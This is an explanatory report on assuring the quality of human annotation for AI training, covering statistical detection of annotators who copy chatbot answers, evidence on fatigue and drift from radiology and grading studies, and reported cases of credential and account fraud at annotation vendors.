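None of these methods works on a preference label without an explanation. There is no text to examine, and a paste log records nothing because the annotator only clicked. The label carries at most one bit of information, and even a wrong label is weak evidence of copying. With the accuracies assumed earlier, an honest expert is wrong on 15% of items and someone who copies the model is wrong on 25%, so one wrong answer raises the odds of copying versus honest work by a factor of only 1.7.

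A project manager might look instead for annotators who always agree with a particular chatbot. An honest expert agrees with the assumed model on 67.5% of items, so the chance of ten agreements in a row is 2%. But good experts are more likely to be wrongly flagged on easy items. If the expert and the model are each right 95% of the time, that chance rises to 37%. The test also misses people who click at random, since they disagree with the model half the time.

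Models have biases as judges, such as favoring longer or more polished answers, and these can show up over many choices. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses only the judgments and the items judged. They trained it on known human and model judgments, using features such as the length and readability of each answer. They scored it with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing scored about 50 in their tests.

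The detector scored 97 or more on reviews of papers for a machine-learning conference, where each reviewer gives several ratings. Its best score on a dataset of preferences between two answers was 74, when it saw four judgments at a time. In a separate analysis, the score rose from 63.9 with one judgment to 85.0 with sixteen. When the researchers reduced a scale of strong and weak preferences to little more than "A" or "B", the score fell from 72.9 to 57.7.

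These figures come from models available in 2025. Li and colleagues found that models closer to human preferences were harder to detect, so current models are likely to be harder still. Mixing the judgments of several models also made detection harder, cutting the detector's score on one dataset of ratings from 99.8 to 66.9.

How well a model blends in also depends on the task. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human at a time with a model and measured whether agreement within the group changed. For film ratings, the group with the model was statistically equivalent to the all-human group. People's tastes in films differ widely, so an odd judgment doesn't stand out. For PolitiFact, a dataset about political claims, they could not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this does not show that the model stood out.

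### Scoring what an annotator adds to the model

Another approach is to test whether an annotator's answers contain anything that the developer couldn't have got from a model, rather than trying to recognise a model's habits. This is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to those of their peers, without an answer key.

Correlated agreement, an older method in this family, scores an annotator by how often they agree with a colleague on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions. The subtraction stops people from earning credit by always choosing the most common answer. But the method fails when people share a chatbot. With the assumed accuracies, two honest experts agree on 74.5% of items and match 50% of the time across different questions, so they score 0.245. Two people who copy the same model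 agree on every item and also match 50% of the time across different questions, so they score 0.50, and the method would rate them as about twice as informative as the experts.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, repaired this by taking the model's answer into account. Their conditioned correlated agreement method works as follows:

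1. The developer has its own model answer the questions, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the questions by the model's answer, so that all the questions on which the model chose A are together.
3. For each question an annotator answered, it picks at random a colleague who answered the same question and adds a point if the two agree.
4. It then takes the colleague's answer to a different question in the same group, and subtracts a point if this matches the annotator's answer to the first one.
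5. It averages the result over the questions in each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

Of the 400 hypothetical items from earlier, the model chose A on 200, and A is better on 150 of those. An expert who is right 85% of the time will choose A on 135 of the 200, or 67.5%, and B on the rest. Two such experts agree on the same question 74.5% of the time, because they are both right on 72.25% of items and both wrong on 2.25%. On two different questions in the group, their answers match with probability 0.675² + 0.325² = 0.561. Each expert's expected score is therefore 0.745 − 0.561, or about 0.18. The group where the model chose B gives the same result.

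An annotator who copies the developer's model will answer A to every question in the first group. An honest colleague chooses A on 67.5% of those questions. The copier therefore matches the colleague at that rate whether their answers are compared on the same question or on different ones, so the bonus and the penalty cancel.

| Annotator | Colleague | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
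|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | Honest expert | 74.5% | 56.1% | 0.18 |
| Copies the developer's model | Honest expert | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0 |
| Copies the developer's model | Another copier | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | Honest expert | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Two annotators who copy a model's answers score zero even if they agree perfectly, because the developer's model already predicts all of their agreement. Honest experts score above zero because they tend to disagree with the model on the same questions, the ones it gets wrong.

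With more than two possible answers, the developer first has to decide which pairs of answers count as agreement. For answers h and l in the group where the model answered k, the method computes

Δ(h, l, k) = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

The first term is how often two annotators give h and l to the same question, and the second is how often they would do so by chance. If Δ is positive, h and l count as agreement. On a five-point scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might count as agreeing.

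Actual scores vary around the expected score. If the developer makes one comparison of each kind per question, the standard error over 100 questions is about 0.065, so an honest expert's expected score of 0.18 is almost three standard errors above zero. Someone who copies half their answers and does the rest honestly has an expected score of 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from either zero or 0.18.

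### Results with simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing collections of human labels. One contains 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers judging each comment. The other, which is closer to expert annotation, contains 10,461 comparisons between two model answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all from Prolific, rated each comparison on a five-point scale.

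Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied a model's answers, some answered at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the workforce. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Phi and Mistral), all now old.

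The researchers compared the new method with four others. The simplest counts how often an annotator agrees with colleagues, and a variant counts an agreement only when the shared answer differs from that of the developer's model. The third is ordinary correlated agreement. The fourth, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the right answers and each annotator's reliability until both settle. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator ranks above a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

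On the preference comparisons, the average AUCs were:

| Model the cheats copied | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximization | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method was clearly better only when the cheats copied GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Against the weaker models, the decades-old expectation-maximization method did as well or better, probably because bad copied answers are easy to distinguish from other annotators' answers. Today's annotators have access to models far better than GPT-4, so the first row is the most relevant. The new method was also steadier in the GPT-4 trials, where its 10th-percentile AUC was 0.77. The other methods' 10th-percentile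 AUCs were between 0.40 and 0.45, worse than guessing. On the offensive and toxic labels, the conditioned method had the highest average for all five models.

An AUC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen cheat will score as more honest than a randomly chosen honest annotator about 15% of the time. A score with that accuracy is useful for deciding whose labels to check, or for judging whether a whole batch contains much human information, but it would be a bad basis for dismissing anyone.

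The developer can run its model on only some of the questions. When copiers made up 15% of the workforce, model answers to half the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model, and answers to a fifth were enough in the easiest cases.

### Where the method breaks down

The method's strongest guarantee covers any kind of cheating, but it holds only if the developer's model accounts for almost everything that the cheats' answers have in common with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition and found that it was generally false. Even two runs of the same model remained correlated after controlling for a third run.

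The method needs only a weaker condition to work against naive strategies, in which a person answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. After accounting for the developer's model's answers, honest annotators must have more in common with each other than cheats have with each other or with honest annotators. This held in almost every test in which the developer used the same model as the cheat. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where two sets of its answers had a remaining correlation of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people. The method still worked fairly well there because most annotators were honest, so most copiers were compared with an honest colleague.

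Annotators' scores depend heavily on which model they copy. Suppose they copy a second model that is also right 75% of the time but whose errors are independent of those of the developer's model. One of these annotators paired with an honest expert has an expected score of 0.13, not far below the expert's own 0.18. Two of these annotators paired together always agree on the same question and agree 53% of the time across different questions, so they score 0.47 and would look far better than two honest experts. Real models share many errors, which would reduce these scores, but the developer can't know by how much.

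Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score for each model that annotators might be using and keeping the lowest result. An annotator who copies from a model should score badly on at least one of them. They argue that copying is less of a concern when each cheat uses a different model, because those annotators agree less with the rest and older methods can detect them. Neither point helps if several annotators use the same model and the developer hasn't thought of it. Other shared shortcuts cause the same problem. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, and the developer's model may account for little of that agreement.

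The method also has no general guarantee against people who work out their own answer and then blend it with the model's. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which two such people score higher than they would by being honest. They consider this kind of cheating complex and impractical, which may be true for someone trying to finish quickly but seems less true for specialists. It is quite ordinary for a doctor to form a view, consult a chatbot and defer to it only when unsure, and the answers still contain some of the doctor's own knowledge.

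The method also becomes less reliable as models improve. Zhang and colleagues designed it for tasks on which human judgment is the standard, and warn that it could reward the wrong kind of agreement if models became much better than people. Even without that problem, swapping the accuracies, so that the model is right 85% of the time and the experts 75%, lowers an honest expert's expected score from 0.18 to 0.06. Over 100 questions, that is only about one standard error above zero, so many honest experts would look like copiers.

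The developer would then need several hundred answers from each person to questions that others have also answered. The annotators in the preference dataset answered about 180 each. Specialists who spend two hours on a single problem cannot easily answer several hundred, and on a panel of three, each can be compared with only two colleagues.

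## What long rating work does to accuracy

A doctor who rates answers without using a chatbot may still judge the fortieth pair less accurately than the fourth. The cause might be fatigue, a gradual shift in the doctor's standards, or a loss of interest in judging accurately.

### Fatigue, drift and disengagement

Fatigue builds up over a session or a day. A tired doctor may skim an answer and miss a sentence that wrongly treats an antibiotic as harmless, but judge well again after a night's sleep. Drift is a gradual change in how an annotator applies the rating standards, and it develops over weeks, often without the annotator noticing. Going through old examples with a colleague may correct it better than rest does.

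A disengaged annotator has stopped trying, like the contractor who told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst answer. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models' training, but wasn't sure it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. With the accuracies assumed earlier, an honest expert would get about 17 of 20 gold items right, someone clicking at random would get 10, and an expert who picks the answer they think is worse would get 3. Sabotage does more harm per label than random clicking, but it can also be detected sooner with gold items.

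Fatigue and disengagement can be hard to tell apart. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, which concerns meetings of cancer specialists, describes competing theories of why decisions get worse with time. In one, people use up a limited capacity for self-control. In others, attention and motivation matter more, and people ease off when further effort no longer seems worth it. If motivation is the main cause, a more interesting item or a higher fee might restore accuracy without rest. A tired annotator may also turn to a language model, and the manager then sees the model's errors instead of the annotator's.

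### Radiologists before and after a working day

Much of the evidence on tired experts comes from radiology, where researchers can compare a reader's judgment with a known diagnosis. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) tested 20 qualified radiologists and 20 still in training (residents). Each read 60 bone examinations, half of them with fractures, once before any clinical work and once after a day of clinical work. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

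Shown one X-ray with a fracture and one without, fresh readers would therefore find the one without a fracture more suspicious 11.5% of the time and tired readers 14.8% of the time, almost 30% more often. The same proportional rise in errors would lower the accuracy of the expert assumed earlier from 85% to about 81%.

The readers also found it harder to focus their eyes at the end of the day. That probably matters more when looking for a hairline crack than when reading a contract clause. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, the test put 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones. Its results can therefore be used to compare early and late readings, but they provide little evidence about change within a single sitting.

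Later experiments, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, reviewed, had mixed results:

| Readers | Task | Rested | After work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 residents | Lung nodules on CT scans | 79% | 75% |
| 22 qualified radiologists | Lung nodules on CT scans | No significant change | No significant change |
| 20 radiologists after eight hours' work, compared with 20 others | Major fractures on CT scans | AUC 0.944 | AUC 0.945 |
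| 12 radiologists and residents, after an overnight shift | Fractures on X-rays | 0.926 | 0.806 |

Experience seems to give some protection. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that in the bone study, too, the decline was greater among residents. This is mildly reassuring for a project that hires senior specialists, if they work within their specialty. When a dermatologist answers questions about blood thinners, their accuracy may decline more like a resident's.

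The overnight study found by far the largest drop in accuracy, but its result reflects lost sleep as well as long work. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports that readers also took longer, averaging 35.9 seconds per case against 24.8. A manager who checks only for suspiciously fast work would miss annotators who slow down in this way.

### Errors over a whole shift

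In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018), Hanna and colleagues studied the records of 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely. They found 4,294 major discrepancies, which are serious disagreements between the first reading and a later check. These errors happened nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

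Radiologists also read more on the shifts with errors, an average of 119 examinations against 68 on all shifts. This sounds like evidence that heavy workloads cause mistakes, but a busy shift also offers more chances to make one. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be about

m + s² / m = 67.6 + 60.2² / 67.6 ≈ 121

where m is the mean volume of all shifts and s is its standard deviation. The observed figure of 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce. Workload may still matter, but this comparison can't show it. Counts of errors by hour need similar care, because they depend on how many scans radiologists read in each hour.

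Rates avoid that problem. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours, whose rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. But Aquino and colleagues describe another study that found the lowest rate of reports with something to learn from between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although radiologists working then handled the most scans per hour.

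Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, also found improvement late in the shift. Senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital corrected 28.9% of junior colleagues' reports from the first part of the day shift and 22.2% from the rest. At night the rate fell from 22.9% to 19.1%. The workload also fell during the shifts, particularly at night, when it dropped from 30 reports an hour to ten. Everyone had rested for at least 24 hours before a night shift. But the seniors were working shifts too, and might have missed more mistakes when they were tired. A project that measures its annotators by how often reviewers correct them has the same weakness.

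### When experts change their threshold

Breast screening provides the largest test of expert attention. An English trial described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton had two readers examine each batch of about 35 women's mammograms. Half the pairs read in the same order and half in opposite orders. If attention faded, the pairs reading in opposite orders should have found more cancers, because one reader would have been fresh for the cases that the other reached last. Both groups found cancer at about the same rate (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06).

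Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, then used the trial's records on 360 experts and more than a million women to study longer sessions. As experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took a typical reader about two hours, the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because there were fewer false alarms. Average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

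Easier cases at the end of each session can't explain this, since recalls fell in the same way when readers worked through the batch backwards. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that the readers instead became less willing to call a doubtful image suspicious. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from skill:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

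Sensitivity is the share of real problems the reader catches. The z function converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, d′ measures skill, and c is the threshold for reporting a problem.

Suppose a doctor checks chatbot answers for dangerous advice, and one answer in ten contains some. At the start of the session, the doctor catches 84% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. If c rises to 0.5 while skill stays the same, the doctor will catch 69% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flag 7% of the safe ones. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 91% because safe answers are much more common. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not see that the doctor was missing more dangerous answers.

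In a study of 148 Norwegian radiologists, also described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases after a break, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. The English readers may have started with such a low threshold that they could raise it without missing many cancers.

A change in an annotator's threshold affects rubric scores more than preference labels. A doctor who has become more lenient is likely to be more lenient towards both answers, so they can still prefer the same one. But when the doctor uses a rubric to decide whether an answer "clearly warns of bleeding", the added leniency changes the score.

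### Examiners who mark in sequence

Marking student work is closer to rubric scoring, and teachers' threshold seems to move the other way. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analyzed grades from a large public university in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*. Work that teachers marked later in a sequence got lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. The difference was three or four points out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading*.

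The simplest remedy, suggested on a University of Michigan page about the research, is to make random grading order the default. This stops the same students from always being marked last, though it doesn't make a tired marker fairer. An annotation project can also randomize the order in which annotators score different models' answers. If they always score one model's answers after another's, the second model may look worse only because it was scored later.

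Many paid experts annotate in the evening after their main job. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that raters of test responses were slightly less accurate on evening shifts than on day shifts, all else equal. Working from home made little difference to accuracy. Fatigue is one possible reason for the evening decline, particularly for people with a second job, but evening shifts were also shorter and gave raters less uninterrupted practice.

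### Three annotators over ten weeks

Drift takes longer to observe. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labelled tweets in that language. After a training round on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The analysis covers the 3,555 tweets that all three labelled.

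The researchers used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth. At those values, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to decide when a political comment is indirect or ironic. Tweet length and the presence of a closely related language explained almost none of the decline.

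Speed didn't explain the drop in agreement either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of that change came early, while agreement was still high. The students also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot" labelling, in which an annotator repeats the same label without thinking. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

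Runs also occur by chance. If an annotator gives each label with a fixed probability p and the tweets arrive in random order, two neighbouring labels match with a probability equal to the sum of the squared label shares, Σp². A run ends whenever the next label differs, so the expected length is

1 / (1 − Σp²)

The final data contain 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, or 15%, 42% and 43%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38, so the expected average run of identical labels is 1.62. In a batch of 500 the standard error is about 0.06, so an average run of 1.7 is within normal variation, but 1.9 is too high to be chance if the label shares stayed the same.

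But the share of each label may have changed. If a student gave 60% neutral labels, 30% negative and 10% positive, runs would average 1.85 in random order, even without any autopilot. That change could come from drift or from a batch with more neutral tweets. The early average of 1.4 is also odd, since three labels in random order should average at least 1.5, but with only 65 training tweets it could easily be chance.

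The study also counts runs of five or more identical labels as a sign of careless work. Chance alone would produce about eight such runs per batch with the final label shares, and about 16 with the 60% neutral mix. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes how a low score on one essay can pull down the score of the next, which would lengthen runs even in a careful, well-rested rater. A fair test would compare each student's runs with those in random shuffles of that student's labels from the same batch.

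### Agreement within a minute

The strongest pattern in the Setswana data concerns how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the 0.98 to a "shared annotation context", in which the students had similar energy levels and views of borderline cases. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live online sessions. They say the students worked independently and could not see each other's labels, but don't discuss whether the students might have conferred.

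Judging by the timestamps, the likelier explanation is that the students worked through the tweets together. Three people who start at the same moment but work independently soon get out of sync, because one stops to think about a tweet that another finishes in five seconds. After 100 tweets they would usually be minutes apart, so many tweets should fall into the second row of the table. Only 120 do, compared with 901 in the first.

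The timing of the jump in kappa also doesn't fit an explanation based on energy. Two students who label the same tweet half an hour apart should be in much the same state of mind, but they agreed no more than students who labelled it several hours apart. Conversation would explain why agreement drops sharply once the labels are more than a minute apart. The timestamps can't prove that the students talked, though, and there may be an innocent reason for the pattern, such as an organised group session.

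Leaving out those 901 tweets lowers the overall kappa from 0.76 to about 0.68. It would probably also make the decline less steep, because the students labelled the early batches much closer together in time. Part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 may therefore be due to a change from joint to separate work. Pressure from tests and assignment deadlines during the later batches could also explain some of it.

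If the students did confer, live sessions would raise kappa partly because the labels would no longer be independent, which would make agreement less informative. A better check for drift is to have annotators relabel a few old items at the start of each batch, which Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend.

### Nine million annotations with little decline

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected crowd workers to get worse over long periods and found almost no change. They analyzed about nine million annotations of images from Mechanical Turk, collected over three to nine months. The busiest 1% of workers on the largest task put in the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days each. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy was:

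| Task | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Describing part of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The first row looks less stable as an error rate, which rose from 2.1% to 3.4%. Still, these changes are small for so much repetitive work. Majority votes among other workers set the standard of correctness, which was also stable. When new workers voted on 15,000 of the items six months later, the result was the same 99.3% of the time.

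These results and the radiology findings can both be true, partly because the workers could stop when they felt tired instead of having to finish a shift. They also had hours to complete a task that took about four minutes. Fatigue may therefore have reduced how much work they did more than how well they did it.

The way Hata and colleagues measured time would also hide fatigue within a session. They divided each worker's career on the task into percentages, from first item to last. The median worker on the description task worked about 23 hours, so a tenth of that career is more than two hours, possibly spread over several days. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% during every two-hour session and recovered overnight, each tenth would average around 85% and the graph would be flat.

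Only 657 of the 2,674 workers who described images reached 100 tasks, and fewer than 6% did on the other two types of task, so the averages leave out anyone who got bored or careless and quit before then. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues rejected work below a quality threshold of either 96% or 70%, and showed some workers their running score. The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, but it affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

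The items were also easy. Checking one question and answer took 4.5 seconds at first and 3.4 with practice, and workers can judge simple facts, such as whether a zebra has stripes, accurately for a long time. The Setswana students had to decide whether an ironic remark was negative, and their judgments on a task like that could drift far more.

The quality of work can also decline in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. About 7% of the long-term workers who described images, and 2% of those who wrote questions, fell back on sentences that suit almost any picture, which were correct but nearly useless. A lawyer might similarly put "cites the relevant law" in every rubric.

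These results apply best to short, factual items that experts do in their own time. They apply less well to a specialist with a weekly quota, a deadline and two-hour problems, who may need the income too much to quit when the work becomes tedious. Hata and colleagues could predict a worker's accuracy at the end of a career from the first five tasks, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. It would be risky to assume that five cardiology items predict accuracy as well.

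### Breaks and session limits

Limits on continuous work go back to the Second World War, when British researchers found that people watching for rare signals began to miss them after about half an hour. Later laboratory studies repeatedly found the same decline, and regulators acted on these findings. Rules call for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening in England and every 20 to 30 minutes in European airport baggage screening, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues.

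Evidence from real workplaces is thinner and doesn't clearly support such short limits. In one airport study they describe, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Radar operators watched for signals that disappeared, whereas a screener or an annotator can look at an item for longer if necessary.

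Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, tested the effect of breaks on 45 British mammography readers. Each read 40 detailed breast scans in a little under two hours. One group took a break every 40 minutes, typically for about eight minutes, and the other worked straight through. Readers without breaks reported more fatigue and blinked more slowly, a physical sign of tiredness, but both groups were 87% accurate.

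The readers without breaks caught fewer cancers in the second half of the session. Their median sensitivity fell from 100% to 90%, while that of readers with breaks stayed at 92%. The fall could be chance (p = 0.09), and because the whole set had only 19 cancers, ten percentage points is about one missed cancer per reader. The two groups also came mostly from different hospitals, because the researchers changed the procedure partway through instead of assigning breaks at random. Partridge and colleagues show that breaks make experts feel better, but they don't establish whether breaks improve accuracy.

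Accuracy may also drop just after a break. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found that seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. In the later English data, too, readers raised more false alarms after a break. The 2024 study therefore recommends uninterrupted sessions whose length the reader chooses. A few practice items after each break might help annotators scoring rubrics settle on a threshold before their scores count.

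The evidence supports limiting the whole working day more strongly than forcing breaks every half hour, because accuracy declines most clearly after a full day, in the last hours of very long shifts or after a night without sleep. But Aquino and colleagues found no evidence-based scheduling rules from radiology societies for after-hours work. Guidance from other fields suggests shifts of no more than nine hours, with at least 11 hours between them. An annotation company that sees only the hours its contractors bill can't apply such a limit to a doctor who logs on after a ten-hour hospital shift.

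Developers could test session lengths directly. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of a spoken-English test on four schedules, which varied the hours worked per day and the time spent continuously on a task. The raters' accuracy was high overall, measured on 5,446 recordings whose correct scores the researchers already knew.

The same design would be expensive with specialists. A developer would need roughly 900 judgments of gold items from rested experts and another 900 from tired ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%. Thirty doctors could provide these if each judged 30 items while rested and 30 while tired. At half an hour per item and $100 an hour, their time would cost $90,000.

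## When claimed expertise is not verified

An applicant for the warfarin task might send a CV that reads "consultant cardiologist, ten years running a blood-thinner clinic". The recruiter needs to find out whether the applicant is the person named on the CV, whether that person held the post, and whether the post makes someone good at judging this item.

An annotator's identity, credentials and competence are separate things to verify, and an annotator can pass one check but fail another. Someone working through a real cardiologist's account misrepresents both identity and credentials. A family doctor who invents years of clinic experience misrepresents his credentials but uses his own name. A pharmacist using someone else's account might judge a drug interaction correctly when a dermatologist with an honest profile might not.

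### The Bulba Experts project

The best-known failure concerns Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google. In *Internal docs*, a 2025 report for the business magazine Inc., Blum described "spammy behavior" by unqualified contractors. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the programme was meant to be staffed by authorities in each field. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors instead submitted large amounts of work that the company's documents described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

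A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but that "there were no verification checks". A former contributor said that many people lacked the advanced degrees the work often called for. Identity checks seem to have been just as weak, since some people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team, which had too few people to track them down, and many spammers still got paid.

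Scale's countermeasures were crude. The company advised supervisors to run submissions through an automatic text detector, and instructed staff in memos to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A country ban excludes qualified experts along with spammers, and does not stop unqualified applicants from other countries.

Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's reply concerns what it delivered. Neither gives the share of bad labels that reached Google. But spam filters work best on gibberish and are much less likely to catch a fluent, plausible but wrong explanation from an unqualified contributor, which is the error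 clients hire experts to avoid.

Even if a company recruits real specialists, other people may do the work. Casilli's polemical commentary *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites an Africa Uncensored investigation, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others kept working for minimal pay. A client should therefore ask what share of its labels came from people with the right degree, since this could be much lower than the share of recruits who hold one.

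Staff can also misuse their control over recruitment. According to Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), former employees said that the manager of Mercor's account with Anthropic signed up two relatives, his father and his brother, as "experts" and paid them bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mercor recovered the money and says no customer lost any. This was more embezzlement than bad labeling, but it suggests that an insider could recruit almost anyone as an expert.

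### Rented accounts

Some annotators pass the sign-up checks and then let someone else do the work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, although the main companies ban the practice. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the trade in accounts for Outlier, which pays people according to the country they live in. Someone in a higher-paid country supplies a phone number, an identity document and tax details. A worker elsewhere then logs in through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in that country. The two split the earnings. One worker in Kenya said the Canadian owner of his account gave him 50%.

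Some of these accounts are for specialist work. When the reporters posed as an account owner looking for workers, that same man offered maths, chemistry and biology. Another, in Nairobi, sent images as proof that he had worked on an Italian account and said his expertise was mathematical problem-solving. A third said he managed a team for maths, physics and chemistry accounts.

These men may be good at mathematics. The first said that people who submit poor work get their accounts suspended, so they have some reason to be careful. But the developer believes it is paying for the judgment of the person who signed up, and any degree on file belongs to that person. One worker can also use several accounts, so when a developer compares answers from different accounts, they may have come from the same person.

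Nobody knows how many labels come from rented accounts. One seller, in a chat group with about 1,000 members, told the reporters that he prepared ten false accounts a day for work, but sellers in this market are unreliable sources. The reporters agreed to buy an account for $70, paid another $30 at the seller's request, and never received a password, so some of the groups that Business Insider counted may be selling nothing.

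Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting and that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud. The account owner in the Canadian case would have passed verification, because the owner was a real person with real documents. Monitoring during the work has a better chance of catching this kind of fraud. The man with the team complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had spotted them.

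Stolen identities are harder to catch, since the real owner doesn't know about the account. According to Forbes, Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks. This is only a suspicion, but courts have dealt with similar schemes in remote IT work. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026) reports a nine-year prison sentence for a New Jersey man whose operation placed North Koreans at more than 100 American companies. The same Fortune article describes how one specialist writes the CV, another sits the interview and a third does the job. An employer therefore learns very little from the interview about the person who does the work.

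### Impostors on calls and in interviews

In the related market of expert networks, investors pay to speak to specialists. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, quotes the chief executive of GLG, one of these networks, as saying that investors want "anybody who knows anything about AI". The demand has attracted impostors, and the networks are responding with extra screening, identity verification and questions designed to trip up AI avatars, computer-generated figures that speak on video calls.

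Persona, which sells identity-checking software, says that GLG extended verification to its experts worldwide within three months. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and it covers identity rather than expertise. A GLG client can at least test an expert's competence by asking a difficult follow-up question. A buyer of preference labels never speaks to the annotator, but an impostor who gives hundreds of judgments leaves far more evidence than one who bluffs through a single call.

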